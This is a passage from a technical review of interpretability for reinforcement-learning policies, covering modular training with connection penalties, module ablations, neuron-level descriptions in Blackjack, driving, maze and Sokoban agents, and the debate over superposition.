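Another network learned to add numbers modulo 59 and formed three parallel modules. They looked independent in the diagram of the network's connections, but removing any one of them cut the accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Only this removal test showed that the network relied on all three. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters whose combined votes correct errors.

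### Training a modular policy

Soligo and colleagues extended this method to reinforcement learning. They used three tasks:

- Dynamic obstacles: the agent must reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles.
- 3D dynamic obstacles: the same task on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid.
- Go to key: the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid.

The policy network receives the coordinates of all objects relative to the agent and has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so the average return equals the success rate. An episode also ends if the agent hits an obstacle, reaches the wrong key or takes 100 steps.

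Training has five steps:

1. Place the neurons of each layer in a row, with neighbouring rows one unit apart.
2. Train with PPO. Between 20% and 30% of the way through, gradually introduce a penalty on connections.
3. At regular intervals, take the ten neurons in each layer with the largest total weight. Let each swap places with whichever neuron in its layer gives the largest reduction in the penalty.
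4. After 4 million steps in the environment, prune every weight below 1% of the largest in its layer, and every hidden neuron whose total weight is below 1% of the largest total.
5. Train for another 2 million steps without the penalty, keeping the pruned weights at zero.

The penalty is

λ · Σ log((dᵢⱼ − 0.95) · |wᵢⱼ| + 1)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength. A straight connection has length 1, and the longest possible one has length √2. A weight of 1 therefore costs about 0.05λ on a straight connection and 0.38λ on the longest. Because of the logarithm, one weight of 2 costs less than two weights of 1 on connections of the same length, which favours a few strong connections over many weak ones.

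Swapping two neurons also moves all their connections, so the policy stays the same and only the penalty changes. Input features and actions can move too. In the trained networks, the horizontal coordinates lined up with the left and right actions, and the vertical coordinates with up and down.

### Isolation and correlation alignment

The ordinary Louvain algorithm does poorly on such networks. It assumes that any two nodes could be connected, but a feed-forward network has connections only between neighbouring layers. The algorithm therefore tends to split a module that runs from input to output into several pieces. Input features with many outgoing connections also lead it to group neurons from different modules into one community.

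Soligo and colleagues use two measures to find better modules. The isolation of a module C is the share of its connection weight that stays inside:

I(C) = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

W_int is the total absolute weight between members of C, and W_ext is the total between members and non-members. The score for a division into modules is the average isolation of its modules, or zero if it puts the whole network into a single module.

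Correlation alignment measures whether neurons that are strongly connected are also active together. It compares a division based on weights with one based on correlations between activations, recorded over 10,000 episodes. The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index, which in its standard form is

ARI = (T − E) / (½(A + B) − E)

A and B are the numbers of neuron pairs that each division puts in the same group, T is the number that both put in the same group, and E is the value of T expected by chance. Identical divisions score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. Suppose the weights divide six neurons into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, while the correlations divide them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The divisions agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, or 67%. But A = 6, B = 7, T = 4 and E = 6 × 7/15 = 2.8, so the index is 0.32.

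The adapted algorithm first runs Louvain on all neurons except the input features, then assigns each feature to the community it connects to most strongly. It then merges neighbouring modules as long as a merger raises the sum of isolation and alignment. Averaged over eight penalty strengths, this raised isolation from 0.72 to 0.92 and alignment from 0.31 to 0.63. Because the algorithm maximises these two measures, the higher scores were expected and aren't independent evidence that it finds the right modules. The features and actions in each module are better evidence, since the scores don't take them into account.

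### Modules for separate directions

As the penalty grew, the policies split into modules by direction of movement. One module linked horizontal coordinates to left and right, another linked vertical coordinates to up and down, and in the 3D task a third handled forward and backward. In both obstacle tasks, strong penalties removed all connections between modules. In the key task, both modules still used the input that identifies the correct key, since neither can choose a direction without it.

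| Task | Fall in return when modules emerge | Reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic obstacles | 11.4% | 90.5% |
| 3D dynamic obstacles | 12.5% | 96.5% |
| Go to key | 0.8% | 89% |

These are averages over ten training runs per task. Training also took 17% longer. The smaller networks are easier to inspect and need less computation to run, but the policies that had to avoid obstacles lost far more performance than the one that only had to find a key. Soligo and colleagues don't report how many of the additional failures were collisions.

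The data on individual actions allow an estimate of the collision rate for one modular policy in the 3D task. The policy failed in 23% of episodes, and its episodes averaged only about 2.6 actions. If more than 2% of episodes had run to the limit of 100 steps, the average would have been higher, so at least 21% must have ended in a collision. It is unclear how much of this is due to the penalty, because there are no matching figures for an ordinary policy.

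The study also lacks the comparison with shuffled weights that Filan and colleagues used, which matters because removing 90% of a network's parameters may isolate its parts regardless of their function. Soligo and colleagues found that the length-based penalty and the swaps affected isolation less as the penalty grew, probably because sparsity alone was then enough to separate the pathways. But sparsity alone wouldn't repeatedly connect horizontal coordinates to horizontal moves across training runs, so the division by direction is unlikely to be an accident.

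### Switching off and reversing modules

To test what a module does, Soligo and colleagues changed its parameters and ran the policy for 10,000 episodes. They either disabled the module by setting all its parameters to −50 or reversed it by changing the sign of each one. The table shows the results for the up/down module of one key-finding policy, with episode lengths calculated from the published percentages.

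| Up/down module | Up/down moves as share of all actions | Successes to failures, up/down moves | Return | Actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 51% | 37:1 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| Disabled | 2.4% | 9:1 | 0.35 | 54 |
| Signs reversed | 98.6% | 1:103 | 0.14 | 80 |

Disabling the module cut the share of up/down moves by 95%. In a policy trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut up/down moves by 91%, but disabling the other only reduced left/right moves from 50% to 28% of all actions.

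The share of up/down moves fell by 95% because episodes became about twenty times as long. The policy made about 1.3 of these moves per episode both before and after the module was damaged. The module clearly affects vertical movement, since an intact policy that needed to move up would normally do so and finish. But the damaged policy spends most of its time in situations that the intact one quickly leaves, so comparing the two networks' choices in the same states would better measure the module's effect.

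The ratio of 1:103 also overstates the danger. After the reversal, only 0.01% of up/down moves led to success, down from 43%, while the share that led to failure hardly changed (1.16% before, 1.03% after). A policy that runs out of time after 100 steps fails once per 100 actions, or 1%. The reversed policy therefore seems to have moved up and down until time ran out, rather than choosing the wrong key more often. The ratio is also imprecise, because 0.01% is rounded and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1:70 to 1:200.

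The method itself causes part of the effect of disabling a module. If hidden activations can't be negative, as with ReLU, weights of −50 leading to an action lower that action's score whatever the module was computing. The test confirms which actions a module is connected to, but provides less evidence about how it uses its inputs. Soligo and colleagues suggest that changing activations instead of parameters may give better insight.

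They also note that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks didn't raise the share of actions that ended in failure, and conclude that the remaining modules could still make decisions. For the forward/backward module of the 3D policy, that share fell from about 9% to 2.4%. But episodes became almost ten times as long, and the share of episodes that failed rose from 23% to 60%. At least 35% of episodes must have ended in a collision, even if as many of the failures as possible were time-outs. A safety property such as "the agent never hits an obstacle" covers the whole episode, and by that standard disabling the module made the policy more dangerous.

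### The opponent's position in Pong

Soligo and colleagues also trained policies for Pong. A single module formed, as one would expect in a game where the paddle moves only up and down. At one penalty strength, every policy still reached the perfect score of 21, and the smallest network to average 21 had 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty.

So few connections were left that the researchers could see the policy relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The policy doesn't need this information to return the ball, but the opponent in training always tries to line its paddle up with the ball, so the paddle's position can substitute for the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues had found the same flaw in other Pong agents in 2024. A policy that depends on this shortcut may fail against an opponent that moves differently.

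The remedy was to remove the opponent's position from the input and retrain. Scores varied more between runs, but some policies still won every game. The readable network was useful because it revealed a fault that a perfect score had hidden. Here the unwanted information came from a single input. A shortcut built from several inputs that the policy legitimately needs would be harder to spot and impossible to remove this way.

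### Separation by axis and the loss of obstacle information

Modules divided by direction don't separate critical states from ordinary ones. The left/right module is involved in both steering towards the goal and avoiding an obstacle, so it matters in both kinds of state. The weights are also the same in every state, so a graph of them can't show by itself which neurons matter when an obstacle is close.

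Complete separation by axis limits how a policy can respond to danger. Suppose an obstacle is one column to the agent's left, either in the same row or three rows up. It blocks a move to the left only if it is in the same row. But if the left/right module receives only horizontal coordinates, its score for each move is the same in both cases, so the policy's preference between left and right must be the same too. The up/down module can raise its scores when an obstacle is in the same row, which might help the agent get away. But because it receives only vertical coordinates, its scores can't depend on whether the obstacle is next to the agent or at the other end of the row.

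Recognising a nearby obstacle requires combining both coordinates, which takes connections between parts of the network that otherwise work separately. The penalty discourages these connections, which may be one reason the obstacle tasks lost more return than the key task.

Soligo and colleagues also observed that as the penalty grew, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. At still higher strengths, they used only information about the goal, even though the task also requires avoiding obstacles. Returns collapsed once the penalty passed a certain strength.

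This is unsurprising given the training objective, because the goal's position is useful in every episode, while an obstacle's position is useful only when the obstacle is in the way. A connection that prevents a collision in one episode out of a hundred adds at most 0.01 to the average return, but it incurs the same penalty as a connection of equal length and weight that the policy needs at every step. The penalty is therefore more likely to outweigh the benefit of detecting a danger when the danger is rarer. Once pruning has removed the connection, the final training without the penalty can't restore it.

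A developer who uses this method for safety should check the modular policy separately, because it may behave differently from the policy it replaces. The tasks are small enough for model checking, since an agent, a goal and three obstacles on 16 cells can be arranged in at most 16⁵, or about a million, ways. Computing the probability of a collision at each penalty strength would show the strength at which the policy begins to lose information it needs for safety.

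### One policy, many weight graphs

Another weakness of structural modules is that two networks that make identical decisions can have very different weight graphs. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the graph but not the network's decisions.

A hand-built taxi policy with two neurons shows how much this matters:

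n1 = max(0, distance − fuel), refuel score = n1
n2 = max(0, fuel − distance), drive score = n2

The policy refuels if the distance is greater than the fuel level and drives if it is smaller. Put distance, n1 and "refuel" in one module, and fuel, n2 and "drive" in the other. Rescaling both neurons by the same factor gives:

| Factor c | Size of incoming weights | Size of outgoing weights | Isolation | Mod |
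|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

All three networks make the same decision in every state. In the last one, the modules look almost completely isolated, although both neurons depend equally on distance and fuel. Correlations between activations don't change, so a co-activation graph of the taxi policy would be the same for all three.

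A penalty on weights partly solves this problem. Increasing c raises the penalty on the incoming connections and lowers it on the outgoing ones, so one value of c minimizes the total penalty. But the isolation measured at that value may not reflect how separate the modules are. Suppose the connections between the two modules have the maximum length and all others are straight. The penalty used by Soligo and colleagues is then smallest when c is about 0.31, so it would raise isolation from 0.50 to 0.85 without changing any of the policy's decisions.

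Filan and colleagues anticipated this when they trained networks to be more clusterable. After every training step, they rescaled each hidden neuron so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias summed to 2. In the taxi example, this rule gives c = 1 and an isolation of 0.50. The rule prevents rescaling from making a network look more modular during training, but it is still a convention, and applying it to the outgoing weights instead would give an isolation of 0.60.

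Soligo and colleagues don't describe any such normalisation. They also don't state which activation function their policies use, and this kind of rescaling would change a policy that uses tanh. If the neurons are ReLU, the problem also affects pruning, because the pruning threshold is a share of the largest weight in the layer. Rescaling alone wouldn't change the policy, but it can push an important neuron's incoming weights below the threshold, and removing those weights would.

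The objection does not affect their clearest result, the obstacle policies trained with strong penalties. The modules in these policies have no connections between them, and because a weight of zero stays zero under any rescaling, they are separate at every scale. Where connections between modules remain, the isolation score depends partly on scale, so tests that change the network and measure its behaviour are more informative.

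### Later modular policies and modules for hazards

Modularity doesn't always reduce performance. In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) trained networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, and gave each action its own community of neurons. In balancing a pole on a cart, a learning rule that encouraged communities raised the average return over training by 65 to 87 points. The best degree of separation between communities depended on the task. Full separation helped most in swinging up a two-part pendulum, but made little difference in landing a spacecraft. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that, on supervised tasks made up of separate functions, a modular network did much better than others on unfamiliar data.

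These modules correspond to actions or functions, not hazards. The modules in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) come closer to representing hazards. The agent has to find food while avoiding obstacles and a moving predator. Its policy contains four small controllers, called "stabilize", "avoid", "approach" and "explore", and a learned arbiter that weights the actions they propose. Over six training runs, this policy's average return was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for a recurrent network without such modules, though results varied widely between runs.

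By the end of training, the arbiter gave nearly all the weight to a single controller at a time. Staples doesn't report which one it was or whether it changed when the predator came close, and acknowledges that such selectivity doesn't guarantee appropriate switching. The same controller might receive most of the weight throughout. The controller named "avoid" doesn't necessarily handle escapes, because nothing in the training objective requires it to. Since the reward penalizes being within three units of the predator, a simple test would be to compare the weight given to "avoid" inside and outside that distance.

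Other researchers use a separate policy for hazards. *Bresa* (2025), a paper on robots that touch objects, describes one policy for the task and another for recovery. A third network estimates the risk of the task policy's action, and the recovery policy takes over if the risk exceeds a threshold. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a risk-aware network to combine two learned driving components with a rule-based safety component.

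*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three policies for humanoid robots that perform flips. One completes the flip, another tries to land on the robot's feet, and the third protects the head and hands in a fall. Two other networks estimate the chance that the first two policies can avoid a fall in the next moments. The robot continues the flip while the flip policy's estimated chance is above 0.2. Below that, it tries to land if the landing policy's chance is above 0.87, and otherwise prepares to fall.

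Ju and colleagues also trained single networks to do all of this, including some that imitated a system with perfect knowledge of which policy would succeed. The three-policy system did better than the best of these on both task success and head impacts. This suggests that separating emergencies from routine control can help, at least for fast movements where the best emergency response conflicts with the task. The result isn't evidence that an ordinary policy develops such a division, because they built it in and trained each policy on its own reward.

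Researchers can also train a single network to form a module for a chosen purpose. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) control which parts of a network learn from which data. Normally, every training example can adjust all the weights. Their method blocks some of these adjustments so that examples with a given label change only the chosen part. The network still uses all its parts to compute its output. In a grid world with two kinds of target, Diamond and Ghost, they trained a policy with a module for each. Ablating the Ghost module steered the policy towards Diamond, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

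Nobody appears to have used this method to separate critical states from ordinary ones, but it would suit that purpose. A researcher could label states by the risk of each action and update a chosen group of neurons only on the critical ones. Ablating that group should then raise the risk in critical states and change little in ordinary ones.

Cloud and colleagues also tested whether information had leaked out of its module. They trained a network to compress images of digits, with 0 to 4 assigned to one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 to the other. A second network that received only the half for 5 to 9 produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half contained little information about them. For a taxi, a similar test would train a second network to recognise critical states from the remaining neurons alone. If it succeeded, the rest of the policy would still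 carry information about danger, even if the ablation had seemed to remove it.

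## Case studies of what neurons do in particular policies

Knowing that a module controls movement along one axis doesn't show what each of its neurons computes. Several researchers have tried to work this out for single trained policies, either by finding a description that fits a neuron's activity or by trying to recover how the network reaches a decision. Two of the studies describe neurons that seem to respond to danger, but the evidence for both comes from recordings.

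### Logical descriptions of single neurons

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a neuron by a logical condition on the state. They studied the card game Blackjack and LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. The researcher first writes a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the left leg touches the ground" or "the player's cards add up to 17". The method then has four steps:

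1. Collect 10,000 states and record the neuron's value in each.
2. Count the neuron as active wherever this value is above zero.
3. Score each concept by its Jaccard similarity with the neuron, which is the number of states where the neuron is active and the concept is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.
4. Combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", keep the ten formulas with the highest scores, and combine these again, up to five concepts per formula. This is called beam search.

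If a neuron is active in 100 states and a concept is true in 120, with 90 states in common, the score is 90/130, or 0.69.

In LunarLander, neuron 19 is active when either leg touches the ground. Neurons 18 and 30 track a combination of descent speed and the state of the legs. Jiang and colleagues call them safety-monitoring neurons and report that they are typically very active in critical phases of the descent, but they don't define "critical". The speeds in the formula appear to range from slower than what they call a moderate descent to much faster. A neuron that is active over this whole range would indicate that the spacecraft is descending, but not whether its speed is dangerous.

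Neurons 18 and 30 have no reported scores. For Blackjack, the scores range from 0.60 to 0.92, but a high score is easy to reach if the concept is nearly always true. Neuron 6 scores 0.89 for "the player does not have 9, 10 or 11". If all totals from 4 to 21 were equally common, a neuron that was active in every state would score 15/18, or 0.83, for the same concept. The search also tries roughly 4,000 formulas for each Blackjack neuron, so some will fit well by luck. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how high the scores get by luck alone.

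### Changing the state instead of the neuron

Jiang and colleagues tested their descriptions by changing the state so that the neuron's condition no longer held. In Blackjack, a player either takes another card ("hit") or stops ("stick").

| Neuron | Condition | Original hand and action | Altered hand and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | player has 17 to 21 | 20 against a 9: stick | 14 against a 9: hit |
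| 13 | player has 6 to 10 | 6 against a 9: hit | 17 against a 9: stick |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 15 against a 9: hit | 15 against a 5: stick |

Each time, the neuron became inactive and the action changed. They conclude that the concepts capture the network's decision-making logic.

The test doesn't isolate the neuron, because changing the hand also changes the activations of many other neurons. Any competent player sticks on 20 and hits on 14, so the first row would look the same even if neuron 28 followed the player's total but had outgoing weights of zero. In the second row, raising the total from 6 to 17 makes neuron 13 inactive, but according to the table's labels it should also activate neuron 28, so either neuron, or neither, could be responsible for the new action.

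The published weights show how large each neuron's effect could be. When the player has 20 against the dealer's 9, neuron 28 has a value of 2.044 and weights of 0.371 for "stick" and 0.157 for "hit". If the layer uses ReLU, the neuron adds 2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157) = 0.44 to the margin of "stick" over "hit". Neuron 17 adds only 0.12 to the margin of "hit" over "stick" in its original hand. Whether either amount decides the action depends on the total margin, which Jiang and colleagues don't report. One could test this directly by keeping the player's hand at 20, setting neuron 28 to zero and checking whether the policy still sticks.

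The only LunarLander test concerned neuron 5. Moving the spacecraft from the right of the pad's centre to the left made this neuron inactive and changed the action from firing the left engine to firing the main engine. Neurons 18 and 30, the supposed safety monitors, were not tested this way.

### Steering through neurons matched to movement

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, did change the neurons themselves. Their method, Policy Dissection, borrows from experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated parts of a monkey's brain and observed the resulting movements. It looks for a neuron whose activity rises and falls at the same rhythm as a movement, such as a car's change of speed:

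1. Run the policy for five episodes and record every neuron and every movement of interest.
2. Divide each recording into short, overlapping windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window. The result is a spectrogram.
3. For each movement, choose the neuron whose spectrogram differs least from the movement's.
4. Compare the timing of the two signals to find out whether a positive or a negative activation increases the movement.
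5. Overwrite the neuron's activation with a constant of that sign, and find a suitable size by trial.

The difference in step 3 depends on the size of the signals as well as their rhythm, so the chosen neuron may not be the one whose rhythm best matches the movement. Doubling a signal quadruples its spectrogram. Unless the signals are first put on the same scale, a neuron that follows the movement perfectly but at twice its size therefore differs from it three times as much as a neuron that is always silent.

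The neurons it selected were nevertheless useful for steering. Li and colleagues trained driving policies on roads with light traffic and no obstacles, then tested them on 20 new maps with three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people helped in the tests by pressing keys that overwrote the chosen neurons.

| Driver | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Steps with human input |
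|---|---|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 75% | 3.37 | none |
| Person overwrites neurons | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| Person takes over steering and throttle when needed | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| Person drives throughout | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

They also trained a four-legged robot to walk over rough ground without any sense of its surroundings. It covered a distance of 6.55 among obstacles on its own, and 16.94 when a person steered it by manipulating neurons in its policy. A robot trained with vision among such obstacles covered 18.64.

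These results show that overwriting the neurons can change a policy's movements in a useful way. But a person noticed each hazard and decided when to press the key, so the results don't show that the same neurons are involved when the policy avoids a hazard by itself. The comparisons also don't include overwriting random neurons. Steering depends on many neurons, and a large constant in almost any of them might turn the car. Researchers could test the steering neuron's normal role by letting the policy avoid an obstacle unaided, then repeating the scene with that neuron held at its value from an empty road.

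### Decision trees for neurons

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes each neuron with a decision tree, fitted to predict the neuron's activation from the state through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each route through the tree is a logical condition, such as "the car is right of the lane centre and is turning further right". The tree predicts the size of the activation, so this method doesn't require a threshold for "active", unlike that of Jiang and colleagues.

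One policy steers a simulated car from camera images. One of its neurons made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane centre than when it was to the left. This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the policy learned from about 200,000 pairs of images and recorded controls, without any reward.

The running policy that Wang and colleagues trained with PPO is more relevant. It controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Neuron 7 follows the phases of the stride. Neuron 3 peaks in situations that could destabilise the runner, such as when a foot touches the ground too early or the body starts to flip forward. Wang and colleagues suggest watching such neurons to detect failures.

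The neuron would be a useful alarm only if it peaked before most falls and seldom at other times, and the two examples can't establish that. They also don't show what the neuron does for the policy. It might help the runner recover, or it might only reflect an unusual body angle. Ablating it during its peaks, and then for equally long periods of normal running, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

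A network's design also affects how easy its neurons are to describe. Wang and colleagues measured how much more information the best-matching neuron carries about a behaviour than the second-best. In the driving task, this gap averaged 0.39 for a sparse design inspired by a worm's nervous system and 0.14 to 0.20 for five other designs. The behaviours came from the fitted trees, so the measure depends on how well the trees describe the neurons.

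### A maze agent and its cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger policy, with 3.5 million weights, that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

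Mini and colleagues first looked for a pattern in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The network processes the maze in channels. A channel is a grid of neurons that all apply the same weights to different parts of the maze. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 neurons. The researchers found by eye that 11 of these channels were active at the location of the cheese.

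To test this, they replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, the replacement should matter only when the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze. Across 200 mazes, the preferred action at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly encode the cheese's location but also carry some other information. Because the replacement values come from real mazes, this test avoids much of the spoofing that a value of zero can cause.

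They then set a single neuron in one channel to +5.5, and the agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure how readily the agent went to each square, they removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability of the moves leading there. This averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also encode the cheese's location.

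The edit often worked as predicted, but it could not send the agent everywhere. Mini and colleagues found where the network represents one of its goals, but did not fully explain how it chooses between the cheese and the corner. This choice is what matters for safety, because a policy can pursue the wrong goal competently.

### Plans in Sokoban agents

Two studies of Sokoban come closer to recovering a decision procedure. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Both studies use the same type of agent, a network with three recurrent layers of 32 channels each that runs through all the layers three times before every move. Each channel has one neuron per square of the board.

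In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about the agent from some of the network's activations, to look for plans. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the board. When the researchers forced the agent to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

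A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution researchers to consider what they can conclude from the presence of information. To test whether the agent used the information their probes found, Bush and colleagues changed its activations. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with two such routes for a box. In each level, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

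| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | With random vectors | Box takes long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of about the same length as the probe's vectors sent the agent the long way in roughly three levels out of ten, so a change of route alone would be weak evidence. The probe's vectors did so much more often, which shows that the agent's route depends on what these activations represent.

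Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a similar agent and identified 59 that hold parts of its plan. In a channel for "right", for example, a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will move right from there. They then studied the weights between these channels and described how a plan forms:

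1. The network activates path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Its recurrent weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights carry these back along the path, which erases it and leaves room for another.
4. If two routes compete, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

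Several interventions support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what channels had stored from earlier steps, while still letting them respond to the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Path channels still mattered more when equal numbers were erased, since erasing a random 37 of them cut the share by 41.3%.

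Taufeeque and colleagues also tested individual steps of the procedure. When they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a level of 40 × 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They attribute the agent's preference for short routes to the two ends of a short path meeting sooner, since the activations don't encode a route's length. They used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

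Correct descriptions of single neurons wouldn't be enough to make predictions like these, because they leave out how the neurons interact. The account is still partial, since 21 channels remain unlabeled and the detailed analysis covers one agent, although the main mechanisms also appeared in four others.

Sokoban would be a good environment for comparing critical and ordinary states. A state could count as critical if at least one available push makes the level unsolvable and another doesn't, and a solver could label small boards by this rule. The negative activations in the third step mark obstacles, which block a move, whereas a push into a corner is possible but makes the level unsolvable. To test whether the agent avoids such pushes by the same mechanism, researchers could remove the negative activations only in critical states and count how many levels become unsolvable.

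### Are neurons the right unit?

All these studies assume that neurons or channels are sensible units to describe, which many researchers doubted for years. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

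The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network that needs more signals than it has neurons can represent each signal as a pattern across several neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three signals:

| Signal | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Low fuel | 1 | 0 |
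| Passenger waiting | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Obstacle ahead | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a signal, the next layer multiplies the activations by that signal's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only one signal is present, the result is 1 for that signal and 0 for the others. If fuel is low and there is an obstacle ahead, the activations are 0.5 and −0.87, and the result for both signals is only 0.5. This arrangement works well as long as the signals seldom occur together, so it could fail in the rare situation where two dangers coincide. No single description would fit the first neuron, and ablating it would disturb all three signals.

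*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job in the language model Qwen3-32B and another 7% have two related ones. He calls the 90% a rough figure that depends on what counts as one job. Many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's job expands gradually. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

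The Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron added the name "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a neuron with a clear meaning may still have little effect by itself.

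Other studies measure how many neurons a model needs at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as the features that researchers extract with a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) pointed out that their sparsity figures come from one model and tested 23 others. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. A researcher could therefore understand every neuron in a large model and still have too many to follow at once.

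The newer evidence comes from language models and, in Cammarata's essay, image classifiers. Nobody in this debate tested policies trained by reinforcement learning. Superposition is less necessary in small policies such as the taxi network, which has far more neurons than input features. But even a few neurons can be hard to interpret, as in Norton's Pong agent, which had three active neurons.

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's activations to make it take a different action. For box movements, this worked in 86.3% of cases when they changed the box-movement channels and 82.5% when they used a probe. For the agent's own movements, channels worked in 53.2% of cases and probes in 20.7%. The probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so reading single channels was simpler and more accurate. But the plan is spread over 59 channels, just as the maze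 agent represents the cheese in at least 11. So although a single channel in these policies can have a clear meaning, the effect of an ablation is easier to predict from a group of channels.

### The lesson of the microprocessor

Even a unit that seems clear and has a measured effect can be misinterpreted. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong and two other video games. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Yet no transistor is dedicated to Donkey Kong, because the transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use. They also found transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the pixels on the screen,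 although no transistor has the function of representing brightness.

The same mistake is easy to make with a policy. Suppose a taxi refuels if its refuel score is higher than its drive score, which is always 5. One neuron adds 4 to the refuel score when fuel is low. Another has the same activation in every state, so it always adds 3.

| State | Refuel score, intact | Action | Refuel score without the constant neuron | Action |
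|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fuel | 7 | refuel | 4 | drive |
| Enough fuel | 3 | drive | 0 | drive |

Ablating the constant neuron changes the action only when fuel is low, so by that test it is a perfect danger neuron, even though it carries no information about fuel. Recording its activation would reveal the mistake here, but not if the neuron varied with something else that happened to change when fuel was low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem in brain research called reverse inference, in which researchers infer a mental function from activity in a region that takes part in many functions.

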